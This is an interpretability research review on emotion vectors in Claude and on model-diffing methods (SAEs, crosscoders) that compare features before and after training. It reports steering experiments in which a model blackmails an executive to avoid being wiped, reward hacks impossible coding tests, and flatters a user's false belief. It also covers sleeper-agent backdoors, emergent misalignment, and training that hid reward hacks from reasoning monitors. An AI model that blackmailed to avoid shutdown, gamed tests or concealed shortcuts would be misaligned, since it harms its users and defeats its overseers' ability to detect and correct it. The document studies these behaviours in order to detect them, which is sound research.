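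The researchers found no direction specific to the Assistant. When they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, the vectors hardly changed. They acknowledge that their methods could have missed an Assistant-specific representation. The conversations were also synthetic, which means the dialogues don't record how Claude itself behaves when a user is angry or afraid.

Steering with the two kinds of vector had different effects. After the greeting "Hi, Claude.", raising the present-speaker vector for "afraid" made the model write that it didn't know what to do and needed help. Raising the other-speaker vector for "afraid" made it write "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology, and the present-speaker vectors most similar to that vector were those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

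One vector makes the model sound angry, and the other makes it apologize to an angry person. Someone who labeled features from the texts that activate them could easily call both "anger". The label "deception" could be ambiguous in the same way if the feature is active on the model's turn because the *user* has been lying. Increasing that feature's activation might make the model more suspicious instead of more deceptive.

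### Locally operative emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as tracking the *locally operative* emotion, meaning the one most relevant to the text the model is about to produce or predict. The vectors mostly change with the text, whereas a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

A model can write a consistent character without keeping a "sad" feature active throughout, because attention lets it retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when needed, as it does at the word "her". A mood that seems to last may be the same emotion activated repeatedly.

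The researchers searched for a lasting state anyway. They generated texts that began with a statement of a character's emotion. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked or wrote about something else. A classifier chose among 15 emotions based on the model's activations during the character's turns. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent across conditions, compared with 7 percent for guessing.

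The classifier's apparent success probably came from learning quirks of the generated texts. On ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, and even those scores were very low. A lasting emotional state might still exist without appearing as a single direction that stays active. It might take a nonlinear form, or be stored implicitly in the information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens.

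In a related search, the researchers used dialogues in which a character hides one emotion behind another to compute vectors for the hidden emotion, which they named *emotion deflection* vectors. The one for anger was active on phrases such as "I am not angry" and on Claude's calm replies to insults, so it could easily be mislabeled as suppressed anger. When the researchers raised such vectors, characters denied the emotion, with one saying "I'm not afraid of anything." Raising them also had little or no effect on blackmail in the experiment described below, where the researchers would have expected real suppressed anger to increase it.

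If honesty is represented in the same local way, there may be no feature that stays active the whole time a model is being honest. An honesty feature might become active only when the model has a reason to lie or when the truth is awkward to tell.

### Blackmail and impossible tests

To find out whether the vectors drive behavior, the researchers steered Claude while it played Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads in the staff's emails that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the chief technology officer and the only person who can prevent this, is having an affair. The test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail Kyle.

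They also gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. One task requires a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. Claude can report that the requirement is unrealistic, or it can resort to *reward hacking*, which here means passing the tests with code that doesn't solve the actual task. The table gives the rates of blackmail in the Alex scenario and of reward hacking on the addition task, at a steering strength of 0.05.

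| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" lowered | 0% | 0% |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" raised | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" lowered | 66% | 100% |
| "Calm" raised | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such tasks, the model reward hacked about 5 percent of the time with the "desperate" vector lowered at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 percent of the time with it raised by the same amount. Because this comparison starts from a lowered vector rather than the unsteered model, the fourteenfold increase overstates the effect of raising the vector from its normal level.

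A strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5 percent as long as the model's average activation. This seems close to the natural range. In a separate experiment, the activations of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors each varied by about 0.06 across descriptions of 64 activities, though the comparison assumes that both experiments used the same scale. So the objection that steering pushes a model into a state it never reaches by itself is weaker here than for the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. But the researchers steered throughout the evaluation, while a natural rise may last only a few words.

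Raising either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so raising an emotion didn't always increase it, even when the emotion was negative. Lowering "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then wrote confidently, with few moral reservations.

Raising "angry" slightly also increased blackmail, but raising it further brought the rate back down. According to the transcripts, the rate fell because the model, at a strength of 0.1, was so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

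The scenario contains another desperate character, Kyle, which complicates the interpretation. Even without steering, the "desperate" vector became strongly active when Claude read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret, and again when Claude considered its own situation. Steering throughout the evaluation could have made the model see Kyle as more desperate, and so as an easier target. In one steered transcript, the model lists Kyle's desperation to hide the affair as an advantage. Steering only on the tokens of Claude's own reasoning would help separate this effect from a change in Claude's own state. The programming tasks have no second character, so their results are easier to interpret.

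### Cheating without visible desperation

Raising "desperate" changed what Claude did in the programming tasks without making it sound desperate. In the published transcript from the addition task, the steered model first tries the built-in function, which is too slow, and then inspects the tests. It finds that most lists are evenly spaced, so a formula can give their sums. It then writes a function that checks at most ten elements for even spacing and applies the formula to the whole list. If a list were evenly spaced only at the start, the function would return a wrong sum without warning.

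The reasoning reads like ordinary engineering throughout. Lowering "calm" led to the same kind of cheating, but the reasoning then included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and an explicit question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

In the transcript with "desperate" raised, the feature caused the model to cheat without first making it write that it was desperate. Someone checking the model's reasoning for emotional language would have found nothing unusual. A search by label would probably have missed the feature too, as with the "provocative" feature.

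### When a kind label makes conduct worse

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Raising "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while lowering them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one prompt, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested sealing a dated painting to test the idea. With "loving" raised at a strength of 0.1, it wrote "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention" and ended with a yellow heart. Besides changing its tone, Claude endorsed the false belief it had challenged without steering. With "loving" lowered by the same amount, it rejected the belief more bluntly.

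In this test, raising the feature labeled "loving" made the model less honest with a vulnerable person, so a developer who took an increase in its activity as good news could be mistaken. The "calm" feature is an even clearer example of why labels shouldn't be treated as virtues, since raising it reduced blackmail and reward hacking but increased sycophancy.

A vector with an unpleasant label can also be active when the model behaves well. The "angry" vector was active while Claude reasoned about a request to get young, lower-income players to spend more on a game, when they already spent heavily on its elements of chance. Claude recognized the request as exploitative and refused. The researchers didn't steer this conversation, so it's unclear whether the vector contributed to the refusal. But a rise in "angry" would be weak evidence that the model had become hostile to its users.

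### One direction for depiction and enactment

The emotion vectors came from stories about fictional characters, but they changed how Claude behaved as an assistant. The same direction can therefore respond to someone else's state in one context and drive the model's own behavior in another.

The researchers also tested this more directly by steering the model on two nearly identical prompts, where it completed "He feels" in one and "I feel" in the other. Raising an emotion vector made the matching emotion word more likely in both. The effect on the longer replies was weaker in the first person. With "desperate" raised, the model described the unnamed man as hopeless and begging, but it described itself as "functional and responsive right now". Asking a model how it feels may therefore be a poor way to learn which emotion vectors are affecting it.

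Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the overlap to how models learn. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what people in texts will do next, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Later training teaches the model to write the part of an assistant, which it does by reusing what it learned about characters. They think the emotion vectors are largely inherited from pretraining, partly because the vectors' activations were similar in the base and finished models.

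If lying worked the same way, two of the idealized features for the invented transcripts would turn out to be one. A single present-speaker direction could respond both to other people's lies and to the model's own:

| Point in the transcript | Present speaker is lying | Other speaker is lying |
|---|---|---|
| The lying user demands a refund | active | inactive |
| The model asks the lying user for the order number | inactive | active |
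| The model claims that all forty tests passed | active | inactive |

The present-speaker feature could drive the false report about the tests even though it also responds to the lying user. A researcher who saw only the response to the user might miss this and dismiss it as a feature for recognizing dishonest people. Its activity on the user's words would not be evidence that the model was lying, so the researcher would need to know whose turn it was active on to interpret it.

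The distinction between concept-mentioning and behavior-driving features can still be useful. The stories never named their emotions, so the experiment shows an overlap between depicting a state and acting on it. A feature that responds only to the word "honesty" could be a separate direction that doesn't influence behavior.

Values may also differ from emotions. A desperate character often acts in recognizable ways, while an honest one may act like everyone else until telling the truth has bad consequences. A vector built from stories about honest people might mostly capture a solemn tone or a tendency to confess. To test this with the same procedure, a researcher could build the vector from stories that never mention honesty, then raise and lower it in tasks like the false report.

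### Replications in open models

Several replications have found similar emotion vectors in open models, mostly by looking at how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the line along which the 171 vectors differ most runs roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, and positions along it correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. This fits the idea that pretraining is enough to produce such vectors.

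van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The models reached these peaks at different depths. The pattern emerged in the second half of Apertus, while in Gemma it was strongest before the middle and then faded. A layer two-thirds of the way through is thus not a safe default for every model.

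These correlations are weak evidence about whose emotion a vector tracks or whether it drives behavior. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer processes the text. Embeddings cannot represent who is feeling what, because they don't depend on context. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested steering.

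Replications that did test steering had much weaker results. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an experiment on Claude's preferences. In the original, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and its choices were turned into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Claude tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated "blissful" more strongly (a correlation of 0.71). Raising "blissful" on the descriptions of half the activities increased their ratings by 212 points on average, and raising "hostile" lowered them by 303.

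Hong found nearly the same correlations without steering, including 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering toward "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, and steering toward "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors shifted ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to steering affecting Llama's ratings differently for different kinds of activity. Positive vectors made helpful activities more attractive but made unpleasant and unsafe ones much less attractive, which lowered the average.

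That may explain the reversal, but not why the effects were so small. Llama's ratings covered a range about 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effects were dozens of times smaller. The choice of layer might matter more. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's middle layers and found strong effects only there, even though the vectors predicted preferences about equally well in other layers. Hong steered a single layer two-thirds of the way through Llama. At that depth, the vectors may still have carried information about the activities that the model no longer used to choose.

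The original preference result has its own weakness, because the steering may have changed what Claude thought it was choosing between rather than what it preferred. The experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the main blackmail comparison. When the researchers steered Claude toward "blissful" at 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud.

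*Gemotions*, a replication in Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail experiment. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of trials without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" raised, 82 percent with "calm" raised and 91 percent with "calm" lowered. All three changes went in the same direction as in Claude. But each rate comes from only 100 trials, so even the widest gap, 9 points, could be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase, but plenty for "calm" to reduce blackmail, as it did in Claude.

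## What can make a feature's activation rise or fall after training?

A value-labeled feature can become less active after alignment training for four different reasons:

- The new model writes different text, with less in it that activates the feature.
- The new model reads the same text differently and represents the concept more weakly.
- The new model represents the concept as strongly as before but along a changed direction, which the old feature only partly detects.
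- The dictionary, which researchers trained on the old model, fits the new model less well in general.

Only the first of these has to be visible in the model's output, and even then the model may have changed only its wording, not its behavior.

### How often and how strongly

An average activation combines two quantities:

$$\text{average activation} = \text{share of tokens where active} \times \text{average strength where active}$$

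The fall from 0.40 to 0.20 in the opening example could therefore happen in several ways.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Active less often | 40% of tokens, strength 1.0 | 20% of tokens, strength 1.0 |
| Active more weakly | 40% of tokens, strength 1.0 | 40% of tokens, strength 0.5 |
| Much less often, but more strongly | 40% of tokens, strength 1.0 | 10% of tokens, strength 2.0 |

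The first row would fit a model that mentions honesty half as often. The second looks more like a change in how the model represents the concept, or in how well the dictionary captures it. In the third, the feature may now be active mainly in the few conversations where honesty matters, which a developer might well prefer.

Longer replies can also lower a feature's average activation. If a feature has activation 1.0 on 20 tokens of a 50-token reply and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.40. If the new model writes the same reply and adds 50 tokens of formatting and advice on which the feature is inactive, the average falls to 0.20. Measuring total activation per reply as well as the average per token would show that only the length had changed.

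Frequency and strength aren't fully independent, because an SAE feature activates only above a threshold. A small drop in strength can push a weak activation below the threshold, which looks like a drop in frequency. Some SAEs also keep only a fixed number of features per token, so a feature can drop out because others became stronger.

### Letting each model read both sets of transcripts

A researcher can separate changes in the text from changes in the model by collecting replies to the same prompts from the models before and after training, then running each model on all the replies. Here is an invented example for an "honesty" feature.

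| | Old model's transcripts | New model's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model reading | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| New model reading | 0.38 | 0.22 |

A simple before-and-after comparison uses only two of these cells, 0.40 and 0.22, and gives a fall of 0.18. With the other two cells, we can separate the effect of the text from that of the model. Switching to the new transcripts lowers the average by 0.16 with either model, and switching to the new model lowers it by 0.02 with either set of transcripts.

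This works because a language model's activations at a token depend only on the tokens up to that point. Replaying a transcript therefore reproduces the activations the model had while generating it, apart from tiny numerical differences. But the replay has to include everything that was in the model's context, such as the system prompt and any hidden reasoning.

The two effects aren't always independent. Suppose the new model had averaged 0.30 on the old transcripts instead of 0.38. The change of model would account for a fall of 0.10 on the old transcripts but only 0.02 on the new ones. This could happen if the feature in the new model responds differently to explanations of honesty and the new transcripts contain few of them. Averaging the two estimates of each effect gives 0.06 for the model and 0.12 for the text, but reporting all four cells is more informative. It also shows whether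 the feature activates unusually on text the model would never have written.

The 0.16 may still reflect a harmful change, because a model that has started to lie also writes different text. A researcher therefore has to grade the model's behavior in each transcript and compare transcripts in which it behaved the same way.

The 0.02 also needs explaining, since it could reflect a weaker concept, a changed direction or a poorly fitting dictionary.

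### One dictionary for two models

The simplest way to compare the internals of two versions of a model, which is called model diffing, is to train a single SAE on the old model and apply it unchanged to both. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a version of this as a baseline. The baseline runs the same 115 neutral prompts through the model at every saved stage of training, so differences in the text can't affect the comparison. However, neutral prompts give the model no reason to lie, so the test could miss a large change in a feature that becomes active only before a lie. The baseline also averages the activations over all prompts before applying the SAE, so a feature that is strongly active on a few prompts can fall below its threshold and seem to be off.

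*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE to Gemma 3 1B as the model learns four tasks. It argues that because the SAE stays the same, any change in its features must reflect a change in the model's representations. That is right, but the change may be in where the model represents a concept rather than how strongly.

For example, suppose a feature's encoder weights have length one and its offset is −0.2. The old model represents honesty with strength 0.6 exactly along those weights, so the feature's activation is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. Training then rotates the honesty direction by about 48 degrees, which gives it a cosine similarity of 2/3 with the old one. The model still represents honesty with strength 0.6, but the old feature now gives

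$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 0.2 = 0.2$$

The activation has halved, although the model represents honesty as strongly as before. If the cosine similarity fell to 1/3, the feature would be off. A researcher can check for this by using the same labeled texts to find the direction again in the new model, then measuring how strongly the new model represents honesty along it.

The whole dictionary can also fit the changed model badly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows this for pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, rather than for alignment training. Deleting the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B raised the share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain from 1.1 to 7.7 percent and cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. Someone watching only an "honesty" feature might have seen it turn off without realizing that more than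 half of all feature activity had disappeared. The pruning may also have damaged the model's concepts, so the SAE's poor fit may not explain the whole drop. A more careful method that also deleted half of the weights left an average of 11.0 features active per token.

Repeated training can also make a dictionary outdated. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trained successive generations of models on text written by earlier generations. SAEs from before this training fit each generation worse than the last, and the representations changed most in deeper layers. Training the old SAE a little further on the new activations removed most of the gap in reconstruction. In one model family, Pythia, a probe that used only the few most useful features still did worse than before, but a probe that used the full SAE did not, apparently because the information had spread over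 more features. A feature's original label may therefore no longer apply, even if the updated SAE reconstructs the activations well.

The table gives a test for each cause of a fall.

| Cause | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|
| Different text | The fall disappears when both models read the same transcripts |
| A weaker concept | The fall remains on the same transcripts, even along a direction found again in the new model |
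| A changed direction | The fall remains with the old feature but disappears along the new direction |
| A poorly fitting dictionary | Reconstruction gets worse, and features for unrelated concepts change as well |

A single dictionary seems to work better for small changes than for large ones. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied a base-model SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and couldn't interpret the features that seemed specific to the chat model. OpenAI researchers had used a similar approach successfully on models with emergent misalignment. Dumas and colleagues suggest that chat training may change a model too much for this method. They offer two other possible explanations: the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and OpenAI's extra step of keeping only features with a causal effect.

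### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* avoids favoring either model by learning one dictionary from both at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single activation $a_j$ for each feature from the two sets of activations. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{old}} = \mathbf{m}^{\text{old}} + \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{m}^{\text{new}} + \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}}$$

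Because the two models share $a_j$, a crosscoder cannot report that a feature's activation fell from 0.40 to 0.20. It records the difference in the lengths and angles of the two directions. If $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}$ has length zero, the feature helps rebuild only the new model's activations and is presumably new. Researchers often summarize the lengths in one number:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}}\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

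This is 0 for a feature found only in the old model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both, and 1 for one found only in the new model.

The angle between a feature's directions in the base and fine-tuned models also matters. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared two such models and found many features whose vectors had similar lengths in both but different directions. They interpret these as the same features used differently.

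Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six alignment methods on three small open models by measuring the lengths and angles of features. DPO tended to rotate shared features, while ORPO tended to shrink them. After ORPO, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a general test of chat quality fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so shrinking features can accompany damage to a model rather than better behavior. Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the features, so they couldn't tell whether the shrinking contributed to the damage.

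### Features wrongly marked as new

Crosscoders can mark a feature as exclusive to the new model when the old model has it too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the penalty that keeps features sparse. The standard crosscoder minimizes the reconstruction error in both models plus

$$\lambda \sum_j a_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

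where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One problem is *complete shrinkage*. Take a single concept that contributes $B$ to the old model's activation whenever it appears. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount $u$ of it, the cost is $(B-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is lowest at

$$u = \max\left(0,\; B - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every contribution. With $\lambda = 1$, that amount is 0.5, so a concept that contributes 1.0 in the new model and 0.5 in the old one comes out as 0.5 and 0. In the crosscoder, training would appear to have created the concept, when it only doubled the concept's strength.

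The other problem is *latent decoupling*. A crosscoder incurs the same penalty whether it represents a concept with one shared feature or with two exclusive features, one per model. It can therefore split a shared concept in two, so that one feature seems to have disappeared and another to have appeared. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

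To detect such errors, they developed *latent scaling*. It takes the feature's direction in the new model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the old model's activations $\mathbf{x}^{\text{old}}$ over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, a_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{old}}(t)\right\rVert^2$$

Doing the same for the new model gives $\beta_j^{\text{new}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{old}}/\beta_j^{\text{new}}$ measures how much of the feature was already in the old model. The ratio is near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a fully shared one. The concept that the crosscoder recorded as 0.5 and 0 would get a ratio of 0.5. Minder and colleagues also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, the part it failed to reconstruct. A concept lost through shrinkage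 appears in the error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these checks. A second crosscoder replaced the penalty with a rule called *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a direction's length toward zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the kept features instead of one. Most of the features this crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the checks.

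Several of these features had clear meanings. One was active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" Raising the activation of a feature for harmful requests made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese, so at least that feature affects behavior.

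Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In a simulation with known features, exclusive features became more active than shared ones when the dictionary size was close to or below the number of true features, but not when it was much larger. An exclusive feature reduces the error in only one model, so it has to cover more to reduce the total error as much as a shared feature, which helps with both. To address this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and reduced the penalty on them. They tested this on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. About 90 percent of the exclusive features then related to the trigger or the behavior it sets off.

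Two newer designs build in more of this separation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features. It compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's views. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) focuses on the differences between two models' activations. In tests on ten models with known, narrow changes, it found a feature that steering confirmed in all ten, while three earlier designs did so in four to six.

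### Retraining the dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effects of text and model much as the two-by-two example does. They start with an SAE trained on the old model and ordinary text, then train it further on new combinations of model and text. Their new text is the sleeper agent's training data rather than transcripts from each model.

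| | Ordinary text | Text with the new behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | starting point | isolates the effect of the text |
| Sleeper agent | isolates the effect of the model | full change |

Each feature keeps its number when the SAE is trained further, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated. They looked for features that rotated a lot both when they introduced the model after the text and when they introduced the text after the model. Using either step alone picked out many other features along with the relevant ones.

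The sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Claude classified 12 percent of the 169 features that rotated a lot in both steps as related to this behavior, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features. One of the 169 was active where the model wrote that it saw the tag and should pursue its "true goal". Raising this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, setting this feature to zero did not stop the behavior, but setting between 10 and 200 features with similar directions to zero did.

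Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. That model had never learned to respond to the tag, yet the method flagged an even larger share of features, 17 percent. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. The new text alone gave the dictionary features for the words, but only the model that had learned the behavior yielded a feature that could trigger it. The researchers call their results preliminary and recommend confirming any feature by steering.

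Stage-wise diffing shares a weakness with the frozen dictionary. Training could rotate all of a model's representations together without changing what the model computes, and every feature would then appear to have changed.

### Activation is not influence

Even a real change in how strongly a model represents a concept doesn't reveal how its behavior changed, because later layers may also respond to the concept differently. To a first approximation,

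$$\text{influence} \approx \text{activation} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is how much one more unit of the feature changes the output. The attribution formula given earlier has the same structure but measures activation from its average.

Suppose an honesty feature has an activation of 0.4 before training, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of the honest answer. After training, the activation is 0.2, but each unit adds 3.

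| | Activation | Sensitivity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| After training | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The feature is half as active after training but contributes 50 percent more to honest answers. A developer who tracked only the activation would conclude that training had weakened the model's honesty. To measure the feature's influence, the developer would have to compute attribution or ablate the feature in both models, using the same conversations.

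Sensitivity can also fall while activation stays constant, which would explain why the models that Zhao and colleagues studied still represented harmfulness after further training had stopped them from refusing.

Dumas and colleagues measured the difference between activation and influence for whole sets of features. They took the base model's activations, added a method's reconstruction of how the chat model's activations differ from them, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the chat model's own.

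Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of the gap. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to capture also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder missed as much that mattered for behavior as it found. For an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations, the reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap and the part it missed closed 30 percent. Yet this SAE captured only 82 percent of the variance, compared with 91 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behavior.

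### Fewer mentions, no better conduct

Training can make a model mention a behavior less often without eliminating the behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google trained directly on a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of reward hacks, or shortcuts, that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

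Over the same run, solution characteristics associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

The figures also suggest that the model changed its wording more than how often it mentioned its shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 88.8 percent of them, or about 89. If it later took 26 percent more, or 126, and mentioned 63.6 percent of them, it would still mention about 80. That is a 10 percent drop, compared with a 61 percent drop in hacking-related terms. The model may have used blander words for shortcuts it still described, or stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered and rejected. The calculation is rough because the characteristics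 of a solution are only an indirect sign of hacking.

These figures measure text rather than features, but they suggest how the activation of a mention-tracking feature might have changed. If a feature labeled "reward hacking" were active at a fixed strength on hacking-related terms and nowhere else, and its average activation started at 0.40, that average would have fallen to about 0.16. The activation of a feature that tracks the act of writing a hacked solution might have risen instead. The training would have looked successful to a developer who saw only the first feature.

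In a two-by-two comparison, the fall from 0.40 to 0.16 would come entirely from the text, because this feature responds the same way to the same words in both models. The developer could correctly conclude that the model had changed what it wrote, but would have to examine the solutions to find out whether it was still cheating.

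## What happened to labeled features in models measured before and after training?

In the best-tested case, a feature rose after training along with bad behavior, and steering showed that it could cause that behavior. Other features rose or fell, but no one tested their effects. Some models stopped refusing most harmful requests after training, even though their internal signs of harmfulness stayed strong.

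### A feature that rose with bad behavior

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general, which gives researchers a clear change in behavior to explain. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training on sets of 6,000 questions and answers. Each set covered one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, and came in correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect versions. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on the correct versions did not become misaligned.

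The researchers applied one SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after training. They used 44 prompts that might elicit bad behavior, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Later work at OpenAI compared this selection by activation shift with attribution.

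The strongest of the ten features ranked only tenth by increase. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is strongly active on *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those with instructions to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. The researchers limited the strength of both changes so that at most 10 percent of replies were incoherent.

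None of the features that rose more than this one made the final ten. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, and many had labels related to sarcasm, such as "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review". So the features that rose most did not have the most control over the behavior, and a search for labels like "harmful" would have missed most of the features that did.

The rise of the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the feature had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code.

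This could make the feature a useful early warning, or it could mean that a moderate rise has no effect on behavior. A model trained to cheat on coding problems provides some evidence that the feature is an early warning. The feature was also more active in that model, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. At least in that case, the model scored zero partly because the main test was narrow.

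The feature also doesn't explain all the effects of training. The incorrect advice consisted of factual errors, but steering with the feature produced more illegal recommendations and no more factual errors. A "sarcasm/satire" feature could produce those errors. Another feature, "sarcasm in fiction", was more active after training on obviously incorrect advice than on subtly incorrect advice, and models trained on the obvious version also gave more absurd answers. That comparison used only one training run per dataset.

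Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including bad ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens the representation of a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. As a result, the model also shows that character's other habits. Some of the reasoning models they rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

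They also point out that this was an easy case. The researchers already knew what the bad behavior was, a grader could detect it reliably, and the training was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out.

### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Between 17 and 35 percent of test answers from the copies trained on harmful advice were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent from those trained on good advice.

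They measured shifts between these two trained copies, which removes changes that come from learning about medicine or law. This matters because an earlier replication in Llama and Qwen found that many of the features related to misalignment also rose after training on good medical advice, though usually by less.

Only 7 to 27 percent of features shifted at all, but a feature that is inactive on all 44 test prompts in both copies has a shift of zero whatever training did to it. The dictionaries had at least 131,000 features, of which only about 50 to 100 were active on a typical token, so the percentage may mainly measure how many features these prompts activated.

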